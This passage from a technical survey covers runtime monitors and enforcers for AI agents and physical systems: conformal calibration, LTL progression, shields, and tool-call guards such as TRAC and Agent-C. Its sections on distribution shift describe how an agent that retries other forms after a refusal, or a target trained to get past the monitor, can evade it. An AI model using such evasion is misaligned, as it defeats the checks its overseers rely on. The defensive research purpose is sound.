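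False blocks also outnumber correct ones when violations are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are forbidden, and the monitor detects 99% of forbidden actions and wrongly stops 1% of permitted ones. It then makes about 10 correct blocks and 100 false ones, so only about one block in eleven is correct. The false-block rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the blocks to be correct.

### Calibrating a threshold

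*Conformal prediction* is a method for choosing a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. It works with any model, however good or bad, and makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution of scores. To limit missed violations, an operator can apply it as follows:

1. Collect k runs that contain forbidden actions and were not part of the training data. These are the *calibration runs*.
2. For each run, find the lowest risk score that the monitor gives to any of its forbidden actions.
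3. Choose a tolerated miss probability δ. Multiply it by k + 1 and round down to get a whole number m.
4. Use the m-th lowest of the k scores as the threshold, and block every action whose score reaches it.

If a new run with forbidden actions comes from the same source, the monitor flags every forbidden action in it with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds because the new run's lowest score is equally likely to take any of the k + 1 places in the ranking of all scores. The monitor misses a forbidden action only if that score is among the m lowest, which has probability m / (k + 1), at most δ.

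With 99 calibration runs that contain violations and an allowed miss probability δ of 5%, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. With δ = 1%, it is the lowest score. With δ = 0.1%, no threshold is low enough, so the monitor would have to block everything. The monitor needs at least 999 such runs to guarantee a miss probability of at most 0.1% without blocking everything.

The argument requires the runs to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2023) points out that independent observations are exchangeable but successive ones from the same run are not, because each depends on the ones before. This is a reason to give each run a single score. The guarantee then covers the whole run and already accounts for errors that compound within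 it.

The choice of calibration data determines which error the guarantee limits. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) calibrates a robot's monitor on action sequences that actually spilled a bottle, which limits missed failures. A fallback controller takes over when the predicted probability of failure reaches the threshold. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates a robot failure detector on successful runs, with a threshold that varies over time. This limits the share of successful runs that trigger any false alarm, but it doesn't limit missed failures, since a detector that never raised an alarm would also meet the bound.

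### Predicting violations in physical systems

Cairoli and colleagues developed *neural predictive monitoring* for systems such as vehicles and medical devices. The monitor has to determine whether the system, from its current state, could break a rule within a certain time. An exact algorithm can often determine this, but too slowly for use at runtime, so the researchers run it in advance on many states and train a neural network to reproduce its answers.

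Conformal prediction then tests both possible answers, "safe" and "unsafe". It rejects any answer that fits the network's output worse than nearly all the correct answers in the calibration data did. If exactly one answer remains, the monitor can use it. If both remain, the case is ambiguous, and if neither remains, the monitor can't trust either answer.

*Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* (2021), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, tested this approach on six simulated systems with noisy and incomplete measurements. A second classifier learned from the conformal results which predictions to discard. When the network worked directly from the measurements, the classifier discarded about 11% of its predictions on average. For a helicopter controller, it caught all 34 wrong predictions and discarded 8% of all predictions. For a pendulum balanced on a cart,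 it caught 301 of 322 wrong predictions but discarded 27%. An enforcer would need a safe way to handle every discarded case.

*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) uses *signal temporal logic* (STL), a relative of LTL for real-valued signals. STL can assign each run a *robustness*, a number that is positive if the run satisfies the rule and larger if it does so by a wider margin. A recurrent network predicts the coming states, and the monitor computes the robustness of the predicted run. It measures how much these predictions overestimate robustness on the calibration runs and derives a safety margin C. It certifies a new run only if the predicted robustness exceeds C.

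One test used a simulated F-16 fighter that must not drop below 750 metres during the next two seconds. With 5,680 calibration runs and δ = 5%, the margin covered the prediction error in 96 of 100 test runs, and no certified run broke the rule. Another test used a simulated car that must stay near the centre of its lane, with 200 calibration runs for each of two controllers. The margin covered the error in 95 of 100 test runs for each controller. One certified run broke the rule, which is consistent with a 95% guarantee.

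Lindemann and colleagues also bounded the prediction error separately at each future step. For the 200 steps of the F-16 test, they divided δ by 200, which gives 0.025% per step. At that level the method needs at least 3,999 calibration runs, and with 5,680 the bound at each step is the largest error in the calibration data. This method is more cautious than using a single margin for the whole run, but it shows which part of the rule is at risk.

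These probabilities average over the choice of calibration runs as well as over the new run, so an operator with an unlucky calibration set may have a higher miss rate than δ. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, use a stricter version that limits this risk. To be 99% confident that the calibration set is good enough, one calibrates for a miss probability of

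δ − √(ln 100 / 2k)

For δ = 5%, this is positive only with more than 921 calibration runs. For δ = 1%, it takes over 23,000.

### One calibration for many rules

*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that works from images and does not need recalibration when the rule changes. The operator fixes a list of basic conditions, such as "the distance to the pedestrian has been large enough for the last K steps", and rules combine these conditions with "and" and "or". The robustness of "A and B" is the smaller of the robustness values of A and B, and the robustness of "A or B" is the larger, so the error in a combined value never exceeds the largest error in its parts. Calibrating the basic conditions once therefore covers every rule built from them.

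They compared two versions at a simulated pedestrian crossing. The first predicts each condition's value over its whole window. The second predicts only current values, such as the present distance, and keeps track of past ones. The second gave tighter bounds for short windows, but the first gave bounds up to four times tighter for long ones. All the windows have a limited length, so the read-send rule would fit this scheme only if reads expired.

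Hoxha and colleagues distinguish a guarantee that holds throughout a run from one that holds at a single, randomly chosen time. For an enforcer that makes 1,000 decisions per run, a 95% guarantee of the second kind allows 50 wrong bounds in every run.

### Learned Markov monitors

Some learned monitors, like ProbGuard, calculate risk from a model of the target. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an aircraft approaching a runway that ground vehicles may cross. The monitor receives noisy reports of the vehicles' positions and estimates the probability of a collision within a fixed number of steps.

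Monitors can be compared with an *ideal monitor*, which averages the risk over all hidden histories that could have produced the observations, weighting each by its probability given those observations. The ideal monitor has the smallest mean squared error of any monitor with the same observations, but it can still be wrong about a particular run. If the target is a hidden Markov model with known probabilities, the kind of state estimation that Stoller and colleagues use can compute the ideal monitor's output.

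The true probabilities are unknown, so Skurka and colleagues learn an interval for each one. The interval for moving from one state to another might start at 1% to 99% and count as much as ten observations. If the target then leaves the first state 100 times and moves to the second in 30 of them, the new limits are

(10 × 0.01 + 30) / 110 ≈ 27% and (10 × 0.99 + 30) / 110 ≈ 36%

The monitor reports the highest risk under any model within the intervals. Where data are scarce, the intervals stay wide and the reported risk tends to be high. Skurka and colleagues call a monitor *cautious* if it never reports a lower risk than the ideal monitor does.

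As the number of sampled runs tends to infinity, the intervals shrink to the true probabilities and the learned monitor converges to the ideal one. This theorem assumes that the target is a hidden Markov model and that the learner is given its states and possible transitions. The training runs must also record the true states, which won't be available to the finished monitor. Like ProbGuard's sampling bound, the theorem doesn't help if the designers chose the wrong states. It also doesn't guarantee that the monitor will be conservative after finitely many runs. If the true probability in the example were 40% and the sample had only 30 moves out of 100 by chance, the interval would exclude the true value.

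Skurka and colleagues compared their monitors with two *model-free* ones, which learn risk directly from data. One used regression and the other a neural network with conformal prediction. On nearly all benchmarks, the interval monitors missed fewer dangerous traces than the ideal monitor did at every alarm threshold, and their false-alarm rates stayed close to the ideal monitor's. The exception was a snakes-and-ladders game in which the learner was missing part of the state. The interval monitor sometimes underestimated the risk in that game, though it still missed far fewer dangerous traces than regression did.

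The conformal monitor was much less accurate than the interval monitors. Skurka and colleagues attribute this to the fact that it was originally designed for systems without randomness, so the result is weak evidence against conformal prediction in general. Their method also had an advantage, because it was given the states and possible transitions. They made a closer comparison with an ordinary hidden Markov model, which has a single estimate for each probability. In a test with two robots, that model underestimated the risk for almost half the traces, while the interval version almost never did.

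These successes were on models with 101 to 2,161 states. On a runway model with 10,760 states, every learned monitor was far from ideal, and an experiment with 21,520 states didn't finish within 12 hours. A model of an AI agent's surroundings would need far more states, so designers would have to choose abstract states, as they do for ProbGuard.

### Enforcement changes the runs

All these guarantees assume that runs in deployment follow the same distribution as the earlier data, and an enforcer can break this assumption by intervening. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) uses the term *endogenous distribution shift* for a change caused by the system's own new controller. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car and a pedestrian. The car's safety margin depends on how pedestrians behaved during calibration, but the new margin changes how the car drives, which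 changes how pedestrians react.

An AI agent may react to refusals in the same way. Suppose the monitor always catches the form used in 95% of forbidden sends and always misses the form used in the other 5%. Calibration on runs without enforcement correctly gives a miss rate of 5%. With enforcement, however, an agent whose first attempt is refused may try another form. If it keeps trying until a send succeeds, every run in which it attempts a forbidden send ends with a missed violation.

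Ending the run at the first block prevents this particular shift. Until then the enforcer has not affected the target, so the run follows the same distribution as before and the calibrated miss rate still applies to the first forbidden action. This works only while the target stays the same from run to run. Training or prompting the target to get past the monitor shifts the target's behaviour towards forbidden actions that the monitor rates as harmless, and the miss rate can rise to any level.

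Changes outside the monitor can invalidate the guarantee. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists traffic density and road visibility as examples for vehicles, and a new tool or a model update could have the same effect on an AI agent. Improving the monitor can also invalidate the guarantee. In the 2021 experiments on neural predictive monitoring, Cairoli and colleagues added cases the monitor was unsure about to its training and calibration data. The calibration data then stopped matching the test data, so the theoretical guarantee no longer held, although coverage typically rose in practice.

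### Corrections for shifted data

If the new distribution is known, one can give more weight to calibration examples that have become more common. Cairoli and colleagues describe this correction for cases where only the inputs change. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) also assumes that a new controller changes which states occur but not how large the prediction error is in a given state. It divides the states into regions and corrects the error bound in each. For the agent that retries after a refusal, the corresponding assumption would be that the monitor is as accurate on retries as on similar first attempts.

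Robust conformal prediction requires only a limit, known in advance, on the size of the shift. For example, if the total variation distance between the old and new distributions is at most 3%, a threshold calibrated for a miss rate of 2% keeps the new rate at or below 5%. In the retrying agent example, the final attempts all take a form that made up only 5% of the calibration data, so the distance is 95% and the bound is useless.

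*Adaptive* conformal prediction adjusts the threshold as errors are discovered. According to *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025), it can handle any distribution shift, but its guarantee is slightly weaker than the robust method's. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues object that guarantees of this type hold only on average over time. A monitor with a long-run error rate of 5% can still miss every violation for a period. The method also requires feedback on which verdicts were wrong, and a leaked file may go unnoticed for months.

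Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' own method updates the controller in small steps:

1. Start with a safety margin that is known to be large enough, for example 2 metres around the pedestrian's predicted path.
2. Drive with this margin, record how far pedestrians actually stray from the predicted path, and calibrate a smaller margin.
3. Calculate how much the planned change in the car's driving could alter the pedestrians' movements, and add this amount to the margin.
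4. Repeat with the new margin.

If the margin calculated from the data is 1.2 metres and the change in driving could shift a pedestrian's position by at most another 0.3 metres, the next margin is 1.5 metres. The guarantee therefore holds in every round, even before the margin stops changing. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) applies the same approach to other types of controller.

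The calculation in step 3 requires a known limit on how strongly the pedestrian's movements depend on the car's. Physical motion often has such limits, but a language model seems unlikely to have an equivalent, since a single refusal can completely change the actions an agent takes afterward.

### Rare violations

Even without distribution shift, a monitor can meet an average guarantee and still miss every violation. If 10 of 10,000 actions are forbidden, a monitor that allows everything gives the right verdict 99.9% of the time, which satisfies a guarantee of 99% correct verdicts.

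Cairoli and colleagues recommend *label-conditional* conformal prediction, which calibrates each class separately. The procedure above does this by using only runs with violations. If one run in 1,000 contains a violation, collecting the 999 examples needed for a miss rate of 0.1% takes about a million ordinary runs. Staged violations are easier to obtain, but the guarantee then applies only to violations like the staged ones.

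Calibrating on violations still averages over kinds of violation. If leaks of medical records make up 2% of the calibration examples, a monitor can miss all of them and still meet a 5% limit on missed violations. Operators can calibrate separately for each kind they have thought of, if they have enough examples of each.

### The difference from soundness

A sound monitor misses no violations on any trace, whereas the conformal guarantee only bounds the probability of a miss. If the calibration runs and the next run all come from the same distribution D, the monitor misses a violation in the next run with probability at most δ.

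A monitor can therefore meet the bound and still accept infinitely many forbidden traces, as long as their total probability under D is small enough. The bound doesn't identify these traces, and if a target always produces one of them, the monitor accepts every run. Lowering δ makes these traces rarer under D but has no effect on such a target.

A bound on a monitor's miss probability amounts to soundness only if it holds for every possible distribution of traces. A deterministic monitor with a fixed threshold must be sound if its miss probability is below 1 under every distribution. If it accepted even one forbidden trace, a distribution that always produced that trace would give a miss probability of 1. The two-state machine for the read-send rule meets this condition without calibration, provided the events it receives are correct.

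## Combining learned components with compiled rules

When the monitored system is an AI agent, a compiled monitor may need a learned model to supply the events it checks. Designers can also run a learned monitor alongside a compiled one, replace a network with a program they can check, or let a model propose changes to the rule. Each combination preserves a different part of the compiled monitor's guarantee.

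### Rewriting the rule after each event

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) describes TRAC, a system in which a language model labels events and a compiled monitor checks their order. After each event, the monitor uses *LTL progression* to rewrite the rule into one that the rest of the trace must satisfy.

Progression works on formulas about the future, so the approval rule needs a new form. Let "φ unless ψ" mean that φ stays true until ψ first becomes true, or forever if ψ never does. The approval rule then has two parts, and both must hold:

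- N: (not send) unless approve
- R: G(revoke → N)

N forbids sending before the next approval, and R brings N back into force after every revocation. The monitor progresses a formula as follows:

- The name of an event becomes "true" if that event has just occurred and "false" otherwise.
- For "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", the monitor progresses each part.
- G φ becomes "(φ progressed) and G φ".
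- "φ unless ψ" becomes "(ψ progressed) or ((φ progressed) and (φ unless ψ))".

After simplification, a short run gives these results:

| Event | Rule for the rest of the trace |
|---|---|
| (start) | N and R |
| write | N and R |
| approve | R |
| send | R |
| revoke | N and R |
| send | false |

The three formulas correspond to the "not approved", "approved" and error states. Progression therefore builds only the automaton states that the trace visits, one at a time. Progression can't handle the switch rule, which has no LTL formula, but a labeller could equally supply labels to the two-state switch machine.

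Progression alone can detect a violation only after it has become unavoidable. Suppose an agent under the read-send rule must also send a report within its first ten steps. If it reads a file before sending the report, a violation is unavoidable, but the formula only becomes "false" when the agent sends something or the deadline passes. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this delay by testing after each event whether any continuation satisfies the remaining formula. An enforcer with this test could refuse the read. The test is weaker than a shield's because it checks only whether some continuation complies, not whether the target can ensure compliance whatever its surroundings do.

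Winkler and colleagues compared progression with monitors that build the whole automaton in advance. One set of tests used rules mined from business process logs, with each rule a conjunction of many constraints. Of 3,637 pairs of a rule and a trace, the automaton method finished 2,621 within three minutes and progression finished 3,535. A combined version, which starts with progression and switches to the automaton once it is ready, finished 3,577. All methods gave the same verdicts. On the pairs that both progression and the automaton method finished, the automaton method took about half as long on average.

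For rules with arithmetic, such as "x must increase at every step", progression finished 32 of 36 problems and the automaton method finished 19. No algorithm can decide every such rule, so either method may run forever.

An automaton suits an enforcer with a few small rules because it needs only a table lookup per event. In the worst case, a progressed formula doubles in size with each event, although Winkler and colleagues rarely saw such growth. Alamdari and colleagues say progression still has advantages for AI agents because operators can add or remove rules without recompiling anything, and people can read the remaining formula.

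### A learned labeller in front of a compiled monitor

TRAC's labeller reads the agent's inputs and outputs and reports which of the rule's conditions are true at each step. Alamdari and colleagues prove that, with perfect labels, TRAC reports a violation only when no continuation of the run can comply with the rule. They call this soundness, but it is closer to what Ligatti and colleagues call transparency, since it rules out false alarms. For the read-send and approval rules, the formula also becomes "false" at the first forbidden send, so with perfect labels an enforcer that checks each send in advance would neither miss a violation nor raise a false alarm.

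Real labellers make mistakes, and a single mistake can affect the verdicts for the rest of the run. But some mistakes cause only false blocks and leave soundness intact:

| Rule | Mistakes that preserve soundness | Mistakes that can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Read-send | invented read | missed read, missed send |
| Approval | missed approval, invented revocation | invented approval, missed revocation, missed send |
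| Switch | none that involve toggles | missed or invented toggle, missed send |

For the read-send rule, an operator can therefore set the labeller to report anything that resembles a read. If the labeller misses a read or a send in at most 1% of runs, the enforcer lets a violation through in at most 1% of runs. Conformal calibration can provide this bound under the same assumptions about the distribution of runs. Biasing the labeller toward over-reporting or under-reporting does not help with the switch rule, because reporting an extra toggle does as much damage as missing one.

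Alamdari and colleagues tested TRAC on logs from three simulated environments: a delivery problem with trucks, a cooking game and a science laboratory. The rules included "deliver package 2 before package 1", "load this package at most once" and "after taking an item, examine it in the next step". The six language models used as labellers correctly labelled 98% to 99% of conditions in the laboratory and 87% to 99% in the cooking game, but only 77% to 79% in the delivery problem. If a labeller reports a loading that never happened, the real loading then counts as a second one and falsely violates the "at most once" rule.

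In the same tests, language models also judged the logs directly, using rules written in ordinary language. TRAC found violations more reliably than these judges, and even with small labelling models it did better than the largest of them. Giving the judges the correct label for every step did not reliably help, which suggests that their main difficulty was keeping track of the order of events.

The comparison's reference verdicts favour TRAC because they came from TRAC itself, run with perfect labels. TRAC could therefore lose points only through labelling errors, while a judge also lost points if it interpreted a rule's wording differently. The judges, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also several generations old.

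A second experiment removed the labelling problem. The models read artificial traces with lines such as "Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer" and judged whether one event occurred and another followed later. Smaller models began to fail when the two events were about ten steps apart, and did little better than guessing at longer distances. Frontier models stayed accurate with events up to 1,000 steps apart, but their accuracy also fell with distance when the rule was a tree of alternatives with 16 possible paths. Stating the rule more precisely, or adding its LTL formula, did not reliably help.

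TRAC can also intervene. At each step it samples several possible continuations from the agent's own model, three steps ahead, and checks them against the rules. If the estimated risk is too high, it does one of three things:

- It samples five outputs and uses the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- It adds the remaining formula, in ordinary language, to the agent's prompt. After a revocation, this might be "do not send before the next approval".
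- It takes the next action from a copy of the model whose only instruction is to obey the rules.

In 40 runs per method and environment, every agent model broke fewer rules with at least one of these interventions, and task performance did not fall significantly. None of the interventions guarantees compliance, because all five samples may break the rule and the agent may ignore the added text. To keep the guarantee, the system also needs a final check that progresses the rule with the proposed action and refuses the action if the result is "false".

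### Monitors in series

A learned monitor can also judge the same actions as a compiled one. Suppose the first monitor halts the target when the trace leaves a set A, and the second halts it when the trace leaves a set B. Together they allow exactly the traces in A ∩ B. If A contains only compliant traces, so does A ∩ B, however unreliable the second monitor is. However, the pair stops every compliant trace that either monitor would stop, so adding a monitor may increase false blocks but cannot reduce them.

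For example, a compiled monitor could enforce the approval rule while a learned one checks approved messages for confidential content. The approval rule keeps its full guarantee, and the learned monitor may catch leaks that the rule does not cover.

If both monitors are learned, the benefit of using both depends on how much their errors overlap. Suppose each misses 5% of violations and wrongly blocks 1% of permitted actions. The pair misses 0.25% of violations if the misses are independent, but still 5% if both monitors miss the same ones. It wrongly blocks between 1% and 2% of permitted actions.

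When monitors refuse actions instead of ending the run, each must update its state only for actions that take effect. Otherwise, if the learned monitor refuses a read that the read-send machine has already recorded, the machine blocks every later send even though the target never read a file.

Letting the learned monitor overrule the compiled one, for instance to allow the message "running ten minutes late" after a read, removes the guarantee. Every violation of the read-send rule is a send after a read, so the learned monitor would determine whether each violation is blocked. The compiled monitor would still save work by clearing all sends before the first read.

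A compiled limit on how often the learned monitor can overrule the compiled rule preserves a weaker guarantee. If the limit is three sends after a read, the monitor and the limit together soundly enforce that bound, which a machine with five states can represent, but a single send may be enough to leak the file.

### Why replacements conflict

Enforcers that replace actions are harder to combine, because the second enforcer can undo the first one's correction. Suppose there is no wind and the vehicle is at position 3 with speed 1. One shield keeps it from passing position 4. A second enforcer adds a rule that the vehicle may not stand still at position 3, perhaps because a road crosses the track there.

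Only holding the speed satisfies both rules, but running the two enforcers in sequence can miss this action in either order. The controller proposes to accelerate. If the shield runs first, it replaces this with braking. Braking would leave the vehicle standing at position 3, so the second enforcer replaces it too. The second enforcer checks only its own rule and may choose to accelerate, which takes the vehicle to position 5. If the second enforcer runs first, it passes the original proposal, and the shield then brakes, which breaks the second enforcer's rule.

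To avoid this conflict, each enforcer can output the set of actions it permits, and the controller can choose from the intersection of these sets. But the intersection may be empty. If the vehicle is also forbidden to stand still at position 4, then at position 4 with speed 1 the shield permits only braking, while the other enforcer permits only actions other than braking. The designer has to solve one game for both rules, which would make the vehicle stop by position 2.

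A learned component can still choose among the actions that such a joint shield permits. If it changes actions after the shield has checked them, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Extracting an automaton from a network

When a rule exists only as labelled examples, a designer can train a recurrent network on them and then extract an automaton from it. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, extract the automaton with Dana Angluin's algorithm, which learns from two kinds of query. Membership queries check whether the network accepts a particular sequence, and equivalence queries check whether a proposed automaton agrees with the network on all sequences.

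Suppose the network has learned the approval rule. It rejects "send" but accepts "approve, send", so the start of the trace and the point after an approval need different states. It also rejects "approve, revoke, send", so a revocation seems to lead back to the starting state. Writes make no difference in either state. After a few more queries, the algorithm proposes the two-state machine with an added error state.

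Khmelnitsky and colleagues used random sequences for the equivalence query. Weiss and colleagues divided the network's possible hidden states into a finite number of regions, which gives a second automaton to compare with the proposed one. If the two automata give different results for a sequence, running the network on it shows which is wrong. The algorithm then either corrects the proposed automaton or divides a region further.

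The search ends when the two automata agree, but both are approximations and may share an error. For example, the network's state might lose an approval after 1,000 events while both automata retain it indefinitely. Checking the extracted automaton against a rule therefore does not prove that the network satisfies the rule.

The designer can avoid this problem by deploying the automaton and discarding the network. An exact algorithm can check whether the automaton accepts any trace that a known rule forbids, and people can read its states. Differences between the automaton and the network then don't affect soundness for that rule. However, nobody has verified that the automaton captures the unwritten requirements the examples were meant to convey. It also still needs a labeller if the raw input is text.

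### Programs that shield a neural policy

A related method applies when the target is a neural network that controls a physical system, such as a drone. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) derive a simple program from the network, prove the program safe and use it as a shield.

One of their examples is a pendulum that the controller has to balance upright. Its state consists of an angle η and an angular velocity ω. It starts within 20 degrees of upright and must stay within 90, with corresponding limits on its velocity. The method has four steps:

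1. Choose a simple form for the program, here a weighted sum of η and ω.
2. Run candidate programs in a simulator, and adjust the weights so that the program acts like the network and avoids unsafe states. The result is the control action −12.05η − 5.87ω.
3. Find a function E of the state that is positive in every unsafe state, zero or negative in every starting state, and never increases while the program is in control. If the search fails, use the counterexample to improve the program.
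4. At runtime, predict the state that the network's proposed action would lead to. If E is zero or negative there, allow the action. Otherwise, use the program's action.

The conditions on E mean that the program can never take the pendulum from a state with E ≤ 0 to an unsafe one. The region where E ≤ 0 serves the same purpose as a shield's winning region, but it works for real-valued states and may leave out some safe ones, so the shield can intervene unnecessarily. In the pendulum simulations, none of the network's actions would have taken the pendulum out of the region. Across a range of control systems, the shield typically added a few percent to the running time.

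The proof covers the program and the switching between program and network. Zhu and colleagues stress that it does not show that the network is safe by itself. The proof relies on correct measurements and on the equations of motion, which they simplify by dividing time into short steps and approximating some terms.

The function E can be expensive to evaluate. For a quadcopter, it is a polynomial with 15 terms. Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, replace this test with a comparison between two commands. Their quadcopter shield computes a safe command

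κ = −0.48η − 1.29ω

and uses it whenever the network's command differs from κ by more than 0.59. At η = 0.5 and ω = 0.2, κ is about −0.5. The shield allows a command of 0 but replaces a command of 0.2. An optimisation procedure selects the threshold to keep unnecessary interventions rare.

In an evaluation on eight control systems, these shields corrected every unsafe command. Compared with Zhu and colleagues' shields, they reduced the added running time by a factor of 2.2 and memory use by a factor of 3.9, and they intervened 1.5 times less often on average. Shi and colleagues verified the formula for κ, but guaranteeing the safety of a command that differs from κ by 0.5 requires a further proof that the system tolerates such deviations at every step.

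### Letting a model propose new rules

Rules can become outdated. Lanotte (2026), in *Protected Cores Are Not Enough*, gives the example of a hospital that requires staff to document an intervention within a certain time after a low-oxygen alarm. If staffing or patients change, violations may become common, and the monitor cannot distinguish an outdated rule from worse care. A model could propose a revised rule, but the revision might reduce violations only by weakening the rule.

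Lanotte lets any model propose revisions and gives the decision to a separate program, the *governor*. The rules have the form "whenever A occurs, B follows within a given time window with at least a given probability". A revision goes through these steps:

1. Before deployment, the designer marks the parts of the rule that no revision may change, and fixes the permitted time windows and probabilities.
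2. When the success rate drops, the model proposes revisions. The governor discards any that alter a protected part or leave the permitted range.
3. The governor selects one candidate and tests it on new events while the old rule stays in force.
4. It activates the candidate once there is enough evidence that the success rate is high enough, both overall and for the protected cases.
5. The new rule applies only to later events. An alarm from before the change keeps the deadline that applied when it went off.

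In step 4, the governor compares the required rate with a lower bound. If a fraction p of q observed cases succeeded, the bound is

p − √(ln(π²q² / 6δ) / 2q)

where δ is the tolerated probability of error. The q² in the logarithm allows the governor to check after every case. An ordinary test does not, because repeated checks give chance more opportunities. In simulations with a required rate of 90% and a true rate of 89.9%, an ordinary test applied repeatedly accepted the candidate in 190 of 1,000 runs, and Lanotte's bound never did. The bound is slow, though. At a true rate of 98%, it needed a median of 1,461 cases.

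Protected cases need a separate test because a good average can hide failures among them. In a simulation of the hospital example, about 10% of 30,000 alarms were critical. The proposed rule extended the time limit, and staff then met the limit for 95.3% of all alarms but only 60.8% of critical ones. A governor that checked only the average activated the rule after 3,321 alarms, while one that also used the separate test never activated it. The separate test requires many observations when protected cases are rare. With a required rate of 90% and δ = 1.25%, the governor needs at least 928 protected cases to activate a rule, even if all of them succeed. If 1% of cases are protected, it has to observe 92,800 cases on average to reach that number.

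Lanotte divides the error probability among successive revisions to bound the chance that the governor ever activates a rule whose average success probability during testing was too low. The bound holds for any proposing model, including a malicious one. It covers only the test period, because a process can behave well until activation and then change. It also depends on which parts the designer chooses to protect.

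For a rule such as read-send, a high success rate is a poor reason to accept a revision, because a rule that permits everything has a success rate of 100%. The governor could check whether the proposed automaton accepts any trace that the current one forbids. If it accepts none, the revision only makes the rule stricter, for example by making approvals expire after 50 events, and activating it cannot cause the monitor to miss violations of the old rule. If it accepts any, a person should decide whether to activate the revision.

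Replacing a rule with a stricter one mid-run can still cause missed violations if the new rule's automaton starts in the wrong state. For example, if an operator replaces the read-send automaton after a file has been read and the new one starts in "no file read", it allows sends that the old one would have blocked. The new automaton therefore has to process the recorded trace before it takes over.

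## Learned guards and compiled rules tested on tool-using agents

AI agents that call tools are well suited to runtime enforcement. The program that runs the agent receives each call as a tool name with arguments before executing it, so an enforcer can refuse the call. The calls so far form a trace with clear events. But whether a call is permissible often depends on text, such as what the user asked for, whether a supervisor agreed, or what an email said. A compiled rule can check the order of calls exactly but cannot interpret this text. A language model can, though it may lose track of the order.

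### A solver that checks each call

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe Agent-C, an enforcer that checks a tool call while the agent is still generating it. Developers write the rules in a small language with five predicates:

- Before(A, B): every call to tool A needs an earlier call to tool B.
- After(A, B): every call to A needs a later call to B.
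- Seq(A, B): the run must contain a call to A and later a call to B.
- Forall(A) and Exists(A): every call to A, or at least one, meets a given condition.

The predicates can include conditions on arguments, earlier outputs and the current state of a tool. In an online shop, for example, the agent may look up an order only after it has successfully identified the customer by email, and only if the order exists and belongs to that customer. The trace might not show whether the order exists or who it belongs to, so Agent-C queries the shop's database.

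The read-send rule is "not Seq(read, send)". The approval rule needs more than Before(send, approve), which would still permit a send after the approval was revoked. A developer could add a condition that the approval system currently lists the approval as valid.

Agent-C handles each call as follows:

1. The model generates a tool name and arguments, and Agent-C checks that the arguments have the right types.
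2. Agent-C looks up any tool state that the rules mention.
3. It adds the call to the recorded trace and translates the trace and the rules into a logical formula.
4. An SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, checks whether any continuation of the trace satisfies the rules.
5. If the solver finds one, the call goes ahead. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call and the model generates another.

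Step 4 is the test for a bad prefix that Winkler and colleagues also use, and it is weaker than a shield's.

With open-weight models, Agent-C can go back to the start of the tool name and make the rejected choice less likely. Commercial providers do not expose the necessary probabilities, so Agent-C has to prompt their models again. After a set number of failed attempts, it records an error message that the model receives at the next step. In a test on retail tasks, Qwen3-8B completed 42.1% of tasks when Agent-C went back and 36.5% when it prompted again. Going back also used about a quarter fewer input tokens.

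Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C allows keeps the trace compliant with the rules. The proof assumes that no other process changes the tools' state in the meantime. It covers only the rules as written, which may differ from what their author intended.

### What the 100% measures

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays customers who contact a service agent. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, each governed by a written policy. They added 17 retail and 17 airline tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids.

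Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with two other guards. DynaGuard is a language model with 8 billion parameters that checks the agent's actions against a policy written in English. AgentSpec uses rules, each consisting of a trigger, conditions and a response. Kamath and colleagues translated the policies into AgentSpec's language themselves. All three guards rejected calls and returned an error message.

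Across three open-weight models and all tasks, unguarded agents followed the policy in 37.79% of runs. The average was 73.8% with DynaGuard, 82.27% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. The ordinary tasks with the largest of the models, Qwen3-32B, also show the effect on task success:

| Guard | Retail: policy followed | Retail: task completed within policy | Airline: policy followed | Airline: task completed within policy |
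|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

The meaning of the 100% score depends on how it was measured. Kamath and colleagues analysed each finished trace, but when describing the metric they don't name the checker or say whether it used the specifications that Agent-C enforces. If it did, the soundness theorem already implies a score of 100%, and the result confirms only that the program works as designed. An independent checker would also have tested whether the specifications capture the written policy.

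Agent-C's 0% harm score adds little to its 100% conformance score. Kamath and colleagues listed the harmful calls for each forbidden goal by hand, but they count a run as harmful only if it makes such calls and also breaks the policy. Any guard with 100% conformance therefore scores 0% for harm.

Task success is more informative, because τ-bench has its own test of whether the agent completed the task. But a run counts as a success only if it also followed the policy, so the unguarded agent could not have scored above 37.7% in retail, while Agent-C scored 53.3%. AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C on the airline tasks.

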